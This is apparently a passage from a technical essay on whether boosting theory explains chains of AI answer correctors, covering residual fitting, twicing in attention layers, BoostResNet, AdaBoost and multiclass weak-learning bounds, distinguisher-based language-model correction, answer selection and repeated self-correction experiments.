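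An example from statistics shows how differently the two ways of chaining behave. A smoother replaces noisy measurements with local averages to reveal the underlying curve. Suppose the data contain a slow wave (the signal) and rapid jitter (the noise). The smoother keeps a share s of each component, with s = 0.8 for the wave and s = 0.1 for the jitter.

Applying the smoother to its own output k times leaves a share s^k of each component. Alternatively, each round can smooth the residual and add the result to the previous estimate. With s = 0.8, the first round recovers 0.8 of the wave and leaves 0.2. The second recovers 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.96. Each round multiplies the unexplained part by 1 − s, so the total after k rounds is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

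| Rounds | Signal, own output | Noise, own output | Signal, residuals | Noise, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.9997 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Composition removes the noise immediately, but repeating it gradually removes the signal too, until nothing is left. Residual fitting recovers nearly all of the signal in a few rounds while slowly bringing back the noise, and if it never stops, it reproduces the original noisy data.

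Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2008), in *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting*, proved the general version of the residual formula and illustrated it with 50 noisy points from a sine curve. Their smoother averaged so heavily that the first fit was almost flat. The fit was very close to the true curve after 500 rounds but had deteriorated after 100,000.

They also found smoothers for which the method fails. The residual shrinks only if 1 − s lies between −1 and 1. If a smoother returned −0.1 of some component, with the sign reversed, every correction would make the residual 10% larger. The popular method of averaging each point's nearest neighbours fails in a similar way, and the fit diverged within five rounds. With methods such as linear regression, s is always 0 or 1. These capture everything they can in the first round, so fitting them again to the residuals changes nothing.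 To make progress, each corrector therefore has to push in the right direction and be able to find something that the earlier ones missed.

The example is a loose analogy for text. A smoother treats every component the same way each time, while a good rewriter copies what is already right, so its s for good content should be close to 1. Still, a rewriter that preserved 99% of an answer's good content in each round would preserve only about 95% after five rounds. A rewriter also receives the original question every time and may restore something that an earlier corrector dropped, which a smoother working on its own output cannot do. The example illustrates why composition and addition need separate theories, but its numbers can't be used to predict how fast a real chain would degrade.

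### From twicing to attention layers

In 1977, before boosting existed, the statistician John Tukey proposed smoothing the residual once and adding the result back to the original fit, a method he called "twicing". *L2 boosting in kernel regression* (2009) points out that twicing is the first step of L2 boosting, which is gradient boosting with squared error.

Twicing has recently been revived in transformers, the standard design for language models. An attention layer in a transformer replaces each token's internal representation with a weighted average over other tokens, so it is a kind of smoother, and a stack of attention layers is a composition of smoothers. In *Transformer Meets Twicing*, Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025) argue that this repeated smoothing makes the representations of different tokens increasingly alike in deep networks. To counter this, they apply twicing within each layer,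 which changes the share that a layer keeps from s to 2s − s², or 1 − (1 − s)².

With the numbers from the smoother example, a layer would keep 0.96 of the signal and 0.19 of the noise. Five such layers in sequence would keep 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82 of the signal and almost none of the noise, while five ordinary layers would keep 0.33 of the signal. A composition can therefore preserve most of the signal if each step first corrects its own residual. In a real language model, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only slightly, from 37.5 to 36.7, but the change required no additional parameters.

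Sargolzaei (2026) goes further in *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* by giving the correction its own trainable weights. A second attention pass works on the difference between the layer's input and the first pass's result, and a learned gate scales the correction, much as shrinkage does in boosting. In a test where a network had to match a noisy pattern to one of 16 stored ones, a single pass was right 46.5% of the time. Feeding the output back in until it stopped changing reduced this to 6.7%, barely above the 6.3% expected from guessing. Correcting the residual instead raised accuracy from 46.0% with one pass to 55.5% with two and 58.1% with four, the theoretical maximum. A fifth pass lowered it to 57.0%.

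Sargolzaei's language models were tiny, with about eight million parameters, but the results were in the same direction. Perplexity fell from 72.2 to 67.9 with the second pass, compared with 69.6 for twicing and 69.0 for an ordinary model about the size of the boosted one. The second pass helped when the network rescaled its numbers before the attention step, because the correction then joined the running total unchanged. Rescaling after the addition distorted the sum, and the second pass made perplexity 9.6% worse. A larger ordinary model improved in both arrangements, so the extra parameters probably didn't cause the harm, although this comparison used only one training run per model.

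This is boosting in a limited sense, because the passes train together instead of one after another, and the residual is measured against the layer's own input instead of a correct answer. But it is good evidence that corrections need to be added to the total unchanged.

### A boosting theorem for layers that compose

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, proved a boosting guarantee for components that feed into each other. Schapire, who proved the 1990 theorem, was one of them. Their subject is the residual network, or ResNet, in which each block receives a list of numbers g(t), called features, and outputs

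g(t+1) = g(t) + f(t)(g(t)).

Each block adds something, but what it adds depends on all the earlier blocks. The ordinary theorems do not apply, because the blocks contribute features and not votes on the label. Huang and colleagues got around this by attaching a temporary classifier to every block. It reads the features at that depth and gives a score o(t) between −1 and 1, where the sign is the predicted label. They then treated the change in score as the block's vote:

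h(t) = α(t+1)o(t+1) − α(t)o(t),

where the α's are scaling factors and α(0)o(0) is zero. When we add up these votes, every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only α(T+1)o(T+1) survives. This is a telescoping sum. If the scaled scores are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the votes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and they add up to 0.9. A composition can thus be written as a sum, and training can discard all the temporary classifiers but the last.

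On its own, this trick guarantees nothing. The scores 0, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2 also telescope, with a last vote of −1.1 that ruins everything before it. The guarantee comes from a weak-learning condition with two parts. Let c(t) be the weighted average of label times score, which is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for useless ones. The first part requires that, for some fixed δ above zero,

(c(t+1)² − c(t)²) / (1 − c(t)²) ≥ δ².

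Each block must therefore close at least a small share of the remaining gap. With δ = 0.1, it must raise c from 0.6 to at least about 0.605, or from 0.95 to at least about 0.9505.

The second part requires that exp(−y·o(t+1)) and exp(y·o(t)), where y is the correct label, not be positively correlated across the weighted examples. The first quantity is large where the new score is wrong, and the second is large where the old score was right. Roughly, a new block must not concentrate its errors on examples the network already had right. If both parts hold for all T blocks, the training error is at most exp(−½Tδ²). For δ = 0.3, this bound falls below 1% after 103 blocks.

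Huang and colleagues tested the method, BoostResNet, on small photographs, training 25 blocks one at a time. On house numbers, it reached 93.8% accuracy on new images, while ordinary training of the whole network reached 83% with the same number of updates and 96.8% with far more. They also ran AdaBoost on the same kind of block, with the blocks voting instead of feeding into each other. AdaBoost was slightly less accurate than BoostResNet on house numbers, at 92.3%, and more accurate on a set of animals and vehicles, at 87.1% against 82.1%, though it used five times as many updates. Feeding blocks into each other evidently has no general advantage over having them vote.

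Later work found that the size of each addition is critical. In *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025) built residual networks from blocks with random weights. A block's output has no effect if it is too small and can obscure information from earlier layers if it is too large. They solved this by fitting a linear map in each block to the current residuals, and the resulting networks outperformed conventionally trained ones on a set of 91 small and medium-sized prediction tasks.

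### Why the theorem does not simply extend to rewriters

The algebra of BoostResNet works for scores from any source. Suppose a judge scored the answer to every training question between −1 and 1 after each rewrite. If those scores met both parts of the weak-learning condition, the same proof would limit the share of questions whose final answer had a negative score. This is an inference from the proof, and it is useful in practice only if real correctors meet the condition.

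There are several reasons to doubt that they would. A ResNet block with nothing to contribute can output zero, and the addition then passes the earlier features on unchanged. Ji and colleagues compare Aligner to a residual block because it copies and corrects, but Aligner has to learn to copy and can fail to do so. BoostResNet also trains each block directly on a loss that gives more weight to the examples the network still gets wrong, whereas a rewriter usually learns to imitate reference corrections, which may or may not improve the judge's score. The second part of the condition also restricts damage to good answers, and the negative scores for some of Aligner's upstream models show that a corrector can do more harm than good.

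The table shows which boosting results carry over to each kind of chain. "Analogy" means the result suggests what might happen, but no theorem covers the case.

| Result from boosting | Rewriting text | Adding logits | Reweighting whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later learner can cancel an earlier mistake | Only by noticing and rewriting it | Yes, until the program draws the token | Yes, among answers the upstream model can write |
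| A learner with no edge can get zero weight | Only by skipping the corrector | Yes | Yes |
| Shrinkage | No exact equivalent | Yes, by adding a fraction of the logits | Yes, by multiplying the energy by a fraction |
| Fitting the residual reduces the training loss | Analogy | Theorem for next-token loss, if the corrector's output correlates with the error and the step is small | Theorem for one ideal energy function, analogy for a chain |
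| Training error falls exponentially while the edge lasts | Inference from BoostResNet, if a judge's scores meet its condition | Theorem for AdaBoost on a fixed list of labels, analogy for free text | Analogy |
| Large voting margins protect against overfitting | Does not apply, as there is no vote | Analogy | Analogy |

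## How good must each corrector be for the chain to improve?

AdaBoost needs only rules that are barely better than a coin toss, provided that the learner can find such a rule for every weighting of the training examples. A corrector that rewrites text has no such baseline, so it needs a different standard. Results on many-label classification, language models and choosing between sampled answers help identify what that standard might be.

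### The AdaBoost bound

Freund and Schapire proved that if every rule has an edge of at least γ, AdaBoost's training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). They proved this by tracking the weights on the examples. Let F(x) be the weighted vote Σ α(t)h(t)(x), and let y be the correct label, +1 or −1.

1. When the vote is wrong about an example, yF(x) is zero or negative, so exp(−yF(x)) is at least 1. The share of mistakes is therefore no larger than the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set.
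2. Each round multiplies an example's weight by exp(−α(t)yh(t)(x)) and then divides all the weights by their sum, Z(t). After T rounds, the weight of an example is exp(−yF(x)) / (N × Z(1) × … × Z(T)). The weights sum to 1, so the average of exp(−yF(x)) equals the product of the Z's.
3. The examples that the rule gets right have total weight 1 − ε(t), and the others have ε(t), so Z(t) = (1 − ε(t))exp(−α(t)) + ε(t)exp(α(t)). AdaBoost's choice of α(t) makes this as small as possible, which gives 2√(ε(t)(1 − ε(t))) = √(1 − 4γ(t)²).
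4. Because 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), each Z(t) is at most exp(−2γ(t)²). Multiplying T of these together gives the bound.

With γ = 0.1, where each rule gets 60% of the weighted examples right, the bound reaches 1% after about 230 rounds. With γ = 0.05 it takes about 920, because halving the edge quadruples the number of rounds. If there are 1,000 training examples and γ = 0.1, the bound drops below one in a thousand after about 350 rounds, so the vote makes no training mistakes.

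Hundreds of rounds are practical when each rule is a tiny decision tree, but not when each is a language model with billions of parameters. For a chain of five, even the sharper form of the bound, the product of the Z's, guarantees an error of at most 10% only if every rule gets about 89% of the weighted examples right. So if correctors behaved like AdaBoost's rules, a short chain would need strong correctors, and the result about weak ones would be of little practical use.

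An edge on every weighting is also harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose all of a learner's rules are right on the same 900 of 1,000 examples and wrong on the other 100. Each rule is 90% accurate, but after the first round AdaBoost gives those 100 examples half of the total weight. Every rule then has a weighted error of exactly 1/2, so boosting stops making progress with 10% of the examples still wrong. More generally, a minimax argument from game theory shows that a learner can have an edge of γ on every weighting only if some fixed weighted vote among its rules gives the recorded label of every training example at least 1/2 + γ of the votes. With γ = 0.05, the recorded label must get at least 55% of the votes even on the hardest examples and on any that are mislabeled.

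### What counts as chance with many labels?

A random guess is right with probability 1/2 when there are two labels and 1/k when there are k. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) explain in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* that with more than two labels, doing slightly better than chance is not enough for boosting to work. Requiring more than 50% accuracy is too strict, because many simple rules fall short of it even though a vote among them would be very accurate.

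*Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a learner that beats random guessing but cannot be boosted. There are three examples, a, b and c, with the correct labels 1, 2 and 3. The learner has two rules. Both label c correctly, but one assigns label 1 to both a and b, and the other assigns label 2 to both. For any weighting of the examples, at least one rule has an accuracy of 1/2 or more, compared with the 1/3 expected from guessing. But both rules give a and b the same label, so no vote between them can get more than two of the three examples right. With only two labels, guessing would also have an expected accuracy of 1/2, so splitting all the weight equally between a and b would show that the learner does not beat guessing.

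A corrector could have the same flaw. It might be unable to tell a nurse's question about dangerous doses from a similar question by someone in crisis, and so treat both the same way. It might still score well above chance on a varied set of questions, but copies of it could never serve both people properly.

Mukherjee and Schapire solved the problem by changing how the weak learner is scored. In one version of their condition, the weights fall on pairs of an example and one wrong label for it. A rule scores +1 on a pair if it gives the right label, −1 if it gives that wrong label, and 0 if it gives any other. Random guessing scores zero on average, and for every weighting of the pairs, the learner must have a rule that scores at least some fixed amount above zero. In the example with a, b and c, suppose half of the weight is on a with the wrong label 2 and half is on b with the wrong label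 1. Each rule then scores +1 on one pair and −1 on the other, which totals zero, so the learner fails the test, as it should. Mukherjee and Schapire showed that a learner meets this condition exactly when some weighted vote among its rules gets every training example right, so the condition is neither too weak nor too strong.

However, it requires the weak learner to solve an unusual scoring problem. In *Multiclass Boosting and the Cost of Weak Learning* (Brukhim, Hazan and colleagues, 2021), the weak learner minimises ordinary classification error instead. The number of training examples the booster needs grows only with the logarithm of k, but each rule must come within about γ/k of the best one available, which can take on the order of k² examples per round. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, k² is ten billion.

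Methods that combine rules by voting cannot avoid this requirement entirely. For some problems, they need on the order of √k rounds, or on the order of √k examples in at least one round. The proof builds a problem in which the vote fails without one particular rule, and hides that rule among roughly k possibilities. A weak learner that only has to be approximately right can keep returning other rules.

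The 2023 work on multiclass boosting avoids the dependence on k by giving the weak learner a shortlist of labels for each example. Whenever the shortlists contain the right labels, the learner must do slightly better than picking from them at random, for every weighting of the examples and every shortlist length. The algorithm starts without shortlists, so the learner may barely beat guessing among all the labels. Over many reweighted rounds, though, it predicts the right label more often than most wrong ones, which narrows each example to about 1/γ candidates, or about ten if γ = 0.1. These candidates become the next shortlist. The process repeats until two labels remain, and ordinary boosting then decides between them. The number of training examples and weak-learner calls needed does not depend on the number of labels, even if there are infinitely many.

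This is encouraging for correctors, since free text is a bit like an infinite set of labels. Narrowing down a few candidate answers may be more realistic than writing the best one. However, the theorem assumes that each example has a single right label, while most questions have many good answers. Random guessing is also useless as a baseline, because a random string of tokens is almost never an acceptable answer and any fluent model beats it. Theories of boosting for text therefore need a different baseline.

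### Boosting a language model with a distinguisher

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) use a distinguisher as the weak learner. It reads a passage and the k tokens that follow, and returns 1 if those tokens look like the model's and 0 if they look real. Its advantage α is the probability that it returns 1 on the model's continuation minus the probability that it returns 1 on the real one, so random guessing has an advantage of zero. Cao and Vempala proved that a distinguisher with advantage α yields a corrected model whose average loss per token is at least α²/4k lower.

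The correction works as follows:

1. Divide the text into consecutive blocks of k tokens, starting from the position that gives the distinguisher the most advantage.
2. At the start of each block, take the model's probability for every possible continuation of k tokens and multiply it by e^(−αd). Unflagged continuations keep their probability, and flagged ones lose a little.
3. Divide by the sum, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

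Suppose a distinguisher flags 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of the real ones, so its advantage α is 0.1. The corrector multiplies the probability of each flagged continuation by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. After rescaling, the flagged share of the model's output falls from 30% to 27.9%. The step is cautious, much like shrinkage, because removing all flagged continuations would give zero probability to a fifth of the real text and make the loss infinite. The distinguisher's advantage is now about 0.08, so using it again would help less, and at some point the chain needs a new one.

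The proof is short. Averaged over real text, the log-probability of a block changes by −α times the share of real text flagged, minus log Z, where Z is the sum from step 3. The term −log Z is at least α times the share of the model's text flagged, minus α²/2. The two shares differ by α, so the gain is at least α² − α²/2 = α²/2 per block. In the example, the guaranteed gain is 0.005 and the actual gain is about 0.009. A text of n tokens has at least n/(2k) blocks, so the gain is at least α²/(4k) per token.

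With k = 10, an advantage of 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.00025 per token, and an advantage of 0.05 lowers it by at least 0.0000625. For a model with a perplexity of 15, an advantage of 0.1 guarantees a drop only to 14.996. Getting from 15 to 14 could take up to 276 corrections with an advantage of 0.1, or 1,104 with 0.05. Halving the advantage quadruples the maximum number of corrections, as in AdaBoost. Each new distinguisher must have its advantage over the model as already corrected.

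Cao and Vempala built on *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022), which proved the same kind of guarantee for whole texts and for single tokens. For whole texts, a distinguisher with advantage α lowers the total loss on the training sample by at least α²/2. This also applies to a sequence of energy functions like the one Deng and colleagues trained. None of them has to be ideal, as long as each can still distinguish the corrected model's text from the training text. For single tokens, the guaranteed reduction is α²/2 per token, or 0.005 with α = 0.1, and the calculation is fast because the sum in step 3 runs over only the vocabulary.

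With longer blocks, the sum runs over every possible continuation, whose number grows exponentially with k. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ continuations of ten tokens. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. In their construction the corrected network stays reasonably small, but its running time is exponential in k, and further corrections multiply it. They consider this inevitable for some kinds of text, because a bad continuation can be easy to recognise but hard to correct. For example, a small program can check whether a list of prime factors is right, but to continue the text "49990139543 =", the model must find the factors itself, which is believed to be intractable for large enough numbers.

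Their main theorem applies the same idea to ordinary training. Suppose a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would do hardly any better. Then no small distinguisher can have much of an advantage over it, because correcting the network with one that did would produce a slightly larger network with clearly lower loss. Training can therefore have the effect of boosting without anyone building a distinguisher. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude from their own version that one may as well train a larger model in the first place. Deng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their energy function mostly did about as well as one larger model.

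For alignment, the main limitation of these theorems is that their target is the training distribution, not human values. If the training text repeats a popular falsehood more often than the model does, a distinguisher can gain an advantage by flagging accurate continuations. Correcting the model then lowers its loss but makes it less truthful. If a large collection of approved answers replaced the training text, the guarantee would be about similarity to those answers, including any length or tone the judge favoured.

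### Choosing among several attempts

Another approach leaves the upstream model unchanged, samples several answers and tries to pick the best. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this works. It separates coverage, meaning at least one sampled answer is good, from identifiability, meaning the available evidence is enough to tell the good answer from the others.

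They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with hidden tests that decide whether a patch is correct. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from OpenAI, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, so a perfect selector would score 79.0%. The actual selector had the same model reject patches that looked wrong, then compare the rest in pairs. It reached 76.4%, a gain of 9.4 points over a single attempt, compared with 12 for a perfect selector.

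More samples can improve coverage without making good answers easier to identify. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good and nothing indicates which one is bad, almost every sample is good, but more sampling won't help a selector spot the bad one. The selector needs other evidence, such as a test, a proof checker or a judge who knows something about the task.

This evidence can be weak. Suppose a judge picks a good answer over a bad one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. If the judge compares them r times, with r odd, and the votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). This is the AdaBoost bound with votes in place of rounds, so about 230 votes are again enough to bring the error below 1% when σ = 0.1, and 15 are enough when σ = 0.4.

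The predicted gain from repeated votes assumes that the votes are independent. If a judge's verdict rests on a wrong analysis of the bug, asking again will probably produce the same wrong verdict. This can be described as a lack of independence or as a negative edge on that pair, but in either case repetition does not help. The SWE-bench results level off quickly. Using only pairwise comparisons, the selector solved 75.5% of the tasks with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. AdaBoost has an advantage here because it trains a new rule for each vote, while a fixed judge tends to repeat its errors.

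Sunkaraneni and colleagues also measured the edge on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. They calculated it as (1 − τ)(a − 1/2), where τ is the share of ties and a is the judge's accuracy when it chooses. On hard mathematics problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters had an edge of 0.40, and selection raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, close to the maximum of 75.0%. On patches written by Qwen3.6-27B, a judge that saw only the patches had an edge of 0.04. Giving it access to the surrounding code raised the edge to 0.09 and the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%. The patches were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from the extra information. On CommonGen, which requires certain concepts to appear in the text, the judge's choices conflicted with the scoring rule, and selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

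Coverage also has a limit, because the upstream model may have no chance of solving some tasks, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 80% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. One attempt then solves 40% of the tasks on average, and eight attempts contain a solution for 79.7%, but more attempts can't raise this above 80%. On SWE-bench, doubling the number of attempts from eight to sixteen raised the maximum by only 0.2 points. Of the tasks that the full system failed to solve, 89% had no correct patch among the eight attempts, so a better judge would not have helped with them.

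All of this concerns selecting answers rather than correcting them. A corrector can in principle repair an answer in one of the upstream model's blind spots, which no selector can do, but the theory does not predict how often it will succeed. The theory also covers sequences of choices, where the chances of failure can add up. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that the task fails can be as high as 20%. The experiments mostly tested a single choice between finished answers.

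### A weak-learning condition for correctors

For a corrector, the natural equivalent of random guessing is copying the answer unchanged. Suppose a judge classifies every answer as good or bad. A weak-learning condition could then require that, in every round, the number of bad answers repaired minus the number of good answers damaged be at least a fraction γ of the answers that were bad at the start of the round. If this holds for T rounds, the share of bad answers falls to at most (1 − γ)^T times its starting value. Guaranteeing a drop from 20% to below 1% therefore takes five correctors with γ = 0.5 and 29 with γ = 0.1. The condition is adapted from boosting theory, and it is an open question whether real correctors meet it.

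Hard cases become more common among the remaining bad answers even though this condition doesn't involve reweighting. Each successful round removes the bad answers that were easiest to repair, so most of those left for later correctors are ones that earlier correctors could not fix. Spoiling good answers also matters more as the chain goes on, because there are fewer bad answers left to repair. If 10 of 1,000 answers are still bad, a corrector that repairs five of them and spoils five of the other 990 makes no progress, even though it repairs half of the bad answers and leaves 99.5% of the good ones intact.

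Averages over a fixed set of questions may also hide a group of users whom the corrector harms. A stricter condition would require the same net gain for every weighting of the questions, though developers could train a new corrector for each weighting. By the minimax argument, this would imply that some random mixture of these correctors repairs every bad answer with probability at least γ and never damages a good one. Real systems probably can't meet this condition. A more realistic version would cover a limited set of weightings, such as those that emphasize particular types of harm, particular languages, or questions that earlier correctors failed on.

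The condition should also account for the severity of errors, because instructions for producing chlorine gas are worse than a curt reply. For two labels, *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class* (2016) shows how to do this by weighting each example by the difference between the cost of a wrong prediction and the cost of a right one. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends boosting theory to learners with unequal costs and several objectives, which is closer to what alignment needs, though its results apply to classification rather than rewriting text.

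To measure γ, developers could run the chain on questions held out of training and have a judge grade each answer before and after every correction. They would need separate counts of repairs and damage, which Aligner's published scores do not provide. The judge should not be the model that wrote or graded the training data, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. If the judge compares the two versions side by side, it should see them in both orders. In the comparisons of Qwen3.6-27B's patches, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders only 74% of the time.

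Developers could then give more weight to the questions whose answers are still bad, train another corrector and measure again, as AdaBoost does. The lowest γ they find matters more than the average, although no finite set of tests can rule out a worse weighting. Detecting a small edge also requires a large test. If a correction changes the verdict on 10% of answers, developers need about 4,000 graded questions to reduce the standard error of the net gain to half a percentage point, and more if most of the weight falls on a few hard questions.

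## What happens when the same corrector is applied repeatedly?

The easiest way to lengthen a correction chain is to run the same corrector again on its own output, which requires no new training. If one pass helps, several might help more. The result depends on the repair rate b, the probability that a pass turns a bad answer into a good one, and the damage rate a, the probability that it turns a good answer into a bad one. If both rates stay the same from pass to pass, we can predict the outcome of any number of passes with simple algebra.

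### The two-state model

Suppose a judge classifies every answer as good or bad, and let p(t) be the share of good answers after t passes. The next pass preserves a share 1 − a of the good answers and repairs a share b of the bad ones, so

p(t+1) = (1 − a)p(t) + b(1 − p(t)).

The share stops changing when damage and repair cancel out, which happens when ap = b(1 − p), or p = b/(a + b). Call this limit L. Subtracting L from both sides of the formula shows that every pass multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − a − b, so

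p(t) = L + (1 − a − b)^t × (p(0) − L).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the limit is 0.20/0.25 = 80%, and each pass removes a quarter of the remaining distance to it. The table shows the percentage of good answers for two upstream models with the same corrector.

| Passes | Weaker upstream model | Stronger upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 68.75 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
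| 10 | 78.9 | 80.6 |

The corrector fixes 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the weaker model gets 400 wrong, so the first pass fixes 80 and makes 30 right answers wrong. The stronger model gets 100 wrong, so the same corrector fixes 20 and makes 45 right answers wrong.

Accuracy approaches the same limit whatever its starting value, so a long enough chain erases the difference between a good upstream model and a poor one. Individual answers keep changing even when accuracy stays at 80%, because each pass corrects 4% of all answers and makes another 4% wrong.

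In this example, lowering the damage rate from 5% to 1% raises the limit to 95%, while doubling the repair rate raises it to only 89%. The limit reaches 100% only if the corrector never makes a correct answer wrong.

Repeating a corrector is not boosting, because the corrector is never trained on the errors that remain. It also eventually fails the weak-learning condition for correctors, because its net gain as a share of the bad answers shrinks as accuracy rises. In the example, the gain is 12.5% of the bad answers at 60% accuracy, 8.3% at 70%, and zero at 80%. A newly trained corrector would have its own rates, so its limit could be higher.

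### Does accuracy follow the predicted curve?

The main tests of this model use language models prompted to revise their own answers, not trained correctors such as Aligner. The algebra is the same for both, but the rates could be very different because Aligner's training includes examples of leaving a good answer unchanged.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula and compared it with five rounds of self-correction. They used eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction following, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. In each round, the model received the question and its previous answer, then answered again. They estimated a and b from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy.

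They also tested whether the starting accuracy matters by replacing Llama3-8B's first answers with mixtures of right and wrong ones, so that accuracy started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value every time, so the chain that began with only correct answers lost some of them.

The prompt can change the limit. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell round after round towards a limit below its starting point. They attribute such failures to a loss of confidence, which makes models abandon correct answers. They also simulated a perfect verifier that freezes an answer as soon as it is right. This made the damage rate zero, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. They conclude that feedback from outside the model is more promising than having a model check itself.

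Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, used the limit to decide when to skip refinement. Their system keeps the first answer if the estimated probability that it is right is at least b/(a + b) plus a margin for error, and refines the answer otherwise. They tested three open reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. For one model, the predicted limits of plain repetition differed from the measured accuracy by 2.88 percentage points on average.

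Their results for plain repetition, without the rule, illustrate the model's main prediction well. The table shows percent accuracy for each maximum number of rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | 8 rounds | 16 rounds | 32 rounds | 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 71.1 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 87.0 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
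| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 75.2 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model started 16 points behind the Qwen model and finished more than two points ahead. This is possible because the limit depends on how well a model revises, not on its starting accuracy. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing on GSM8K, and its score fell on AMC 2023, although that test is so small that one question is worth 2.5 points. Nearly all the lasting gains came within the first eight or sixteen rounds.

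The skip rule's contribution is less clear. With the Qwen model and at most eight rounds, the full system reached 93.9% on GSM8K, compared with 88.4% for plain repetition. But removing only the skip rule left accuracy at 93.9%, as did removing only the separate stopping rule. The system also uses a trained verifier to score each answer, so its results do not come from the two-state model alone. Small differences also call for caution, because Wang and colleagues report accuracies of both 70.0% and 63.3% for what appears to be the same setup on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.

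### What a vote across independent chains adds

Even at its limit, a single chain is sometimes wrong. One remedy is to run several chains on the same question, each from its own first answer, and take the most common final answer. Suppose the chains are independent. If each has an 80% chance of ending with the right answer to a question, a majority of nine is right 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance and all the wrong chains give the same answer, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

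In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right answer can win the vote even if most chains are wrong. Voting can therefore succeed when the damage rate is higher than the repair rate.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, 2025) tested repeated correction with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model failed to solve nine of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even by majority vote over 128 attempts. For each of the nine, they ran 64 chains of up to 80 rounds. In every round, the model checked its solution and then revised it, whatever the check had found. The final vote counted the answers from the last ten rounds of all 64 chains.

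The vote was right for five of the nine problems. In three of those five, only 40%, 25% and 20% of the 640 answers were right. The chains for the 20% problem had roughly settled, so under the two-state model the damage rate was about four times the repair rate. For the 25% problem, none of the 128 initial attempts was right. A single chain of 80 rounds used about ten million tokens.

Many noisy rounds worked better here than careful checking. Liu and colleagues also tried a procedure that accepts a solution after five successful checks in a row and gives up after ten failed ones. It solved only two of the nine problems because the model's unreliable checks made some chains give up too early and others accept wrong solutions.

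*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter chains, using four models on five mathematics benchmarks. Each model ran eight chains of four rounds, followed by a vote. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% with an ordinary vote among eight answers to 58.0%, while the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chains beat an ordinary vote on four of the five benchmarks but did worse on AIME 2025.

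Individual corrections were often unhelpful. For some models and rounds, they turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse, yet voting across the chains was still more accurate than the first answers. In one geometry problem, for example, five of the eight chains ended at the correct angle of 28 degrees. The other three ended at 112, 62 and 152 degrees, so each wrong answer got only one vote. The chain that ended at 112 had reached the right answer in the second and third rounds and lost it in the fourth.

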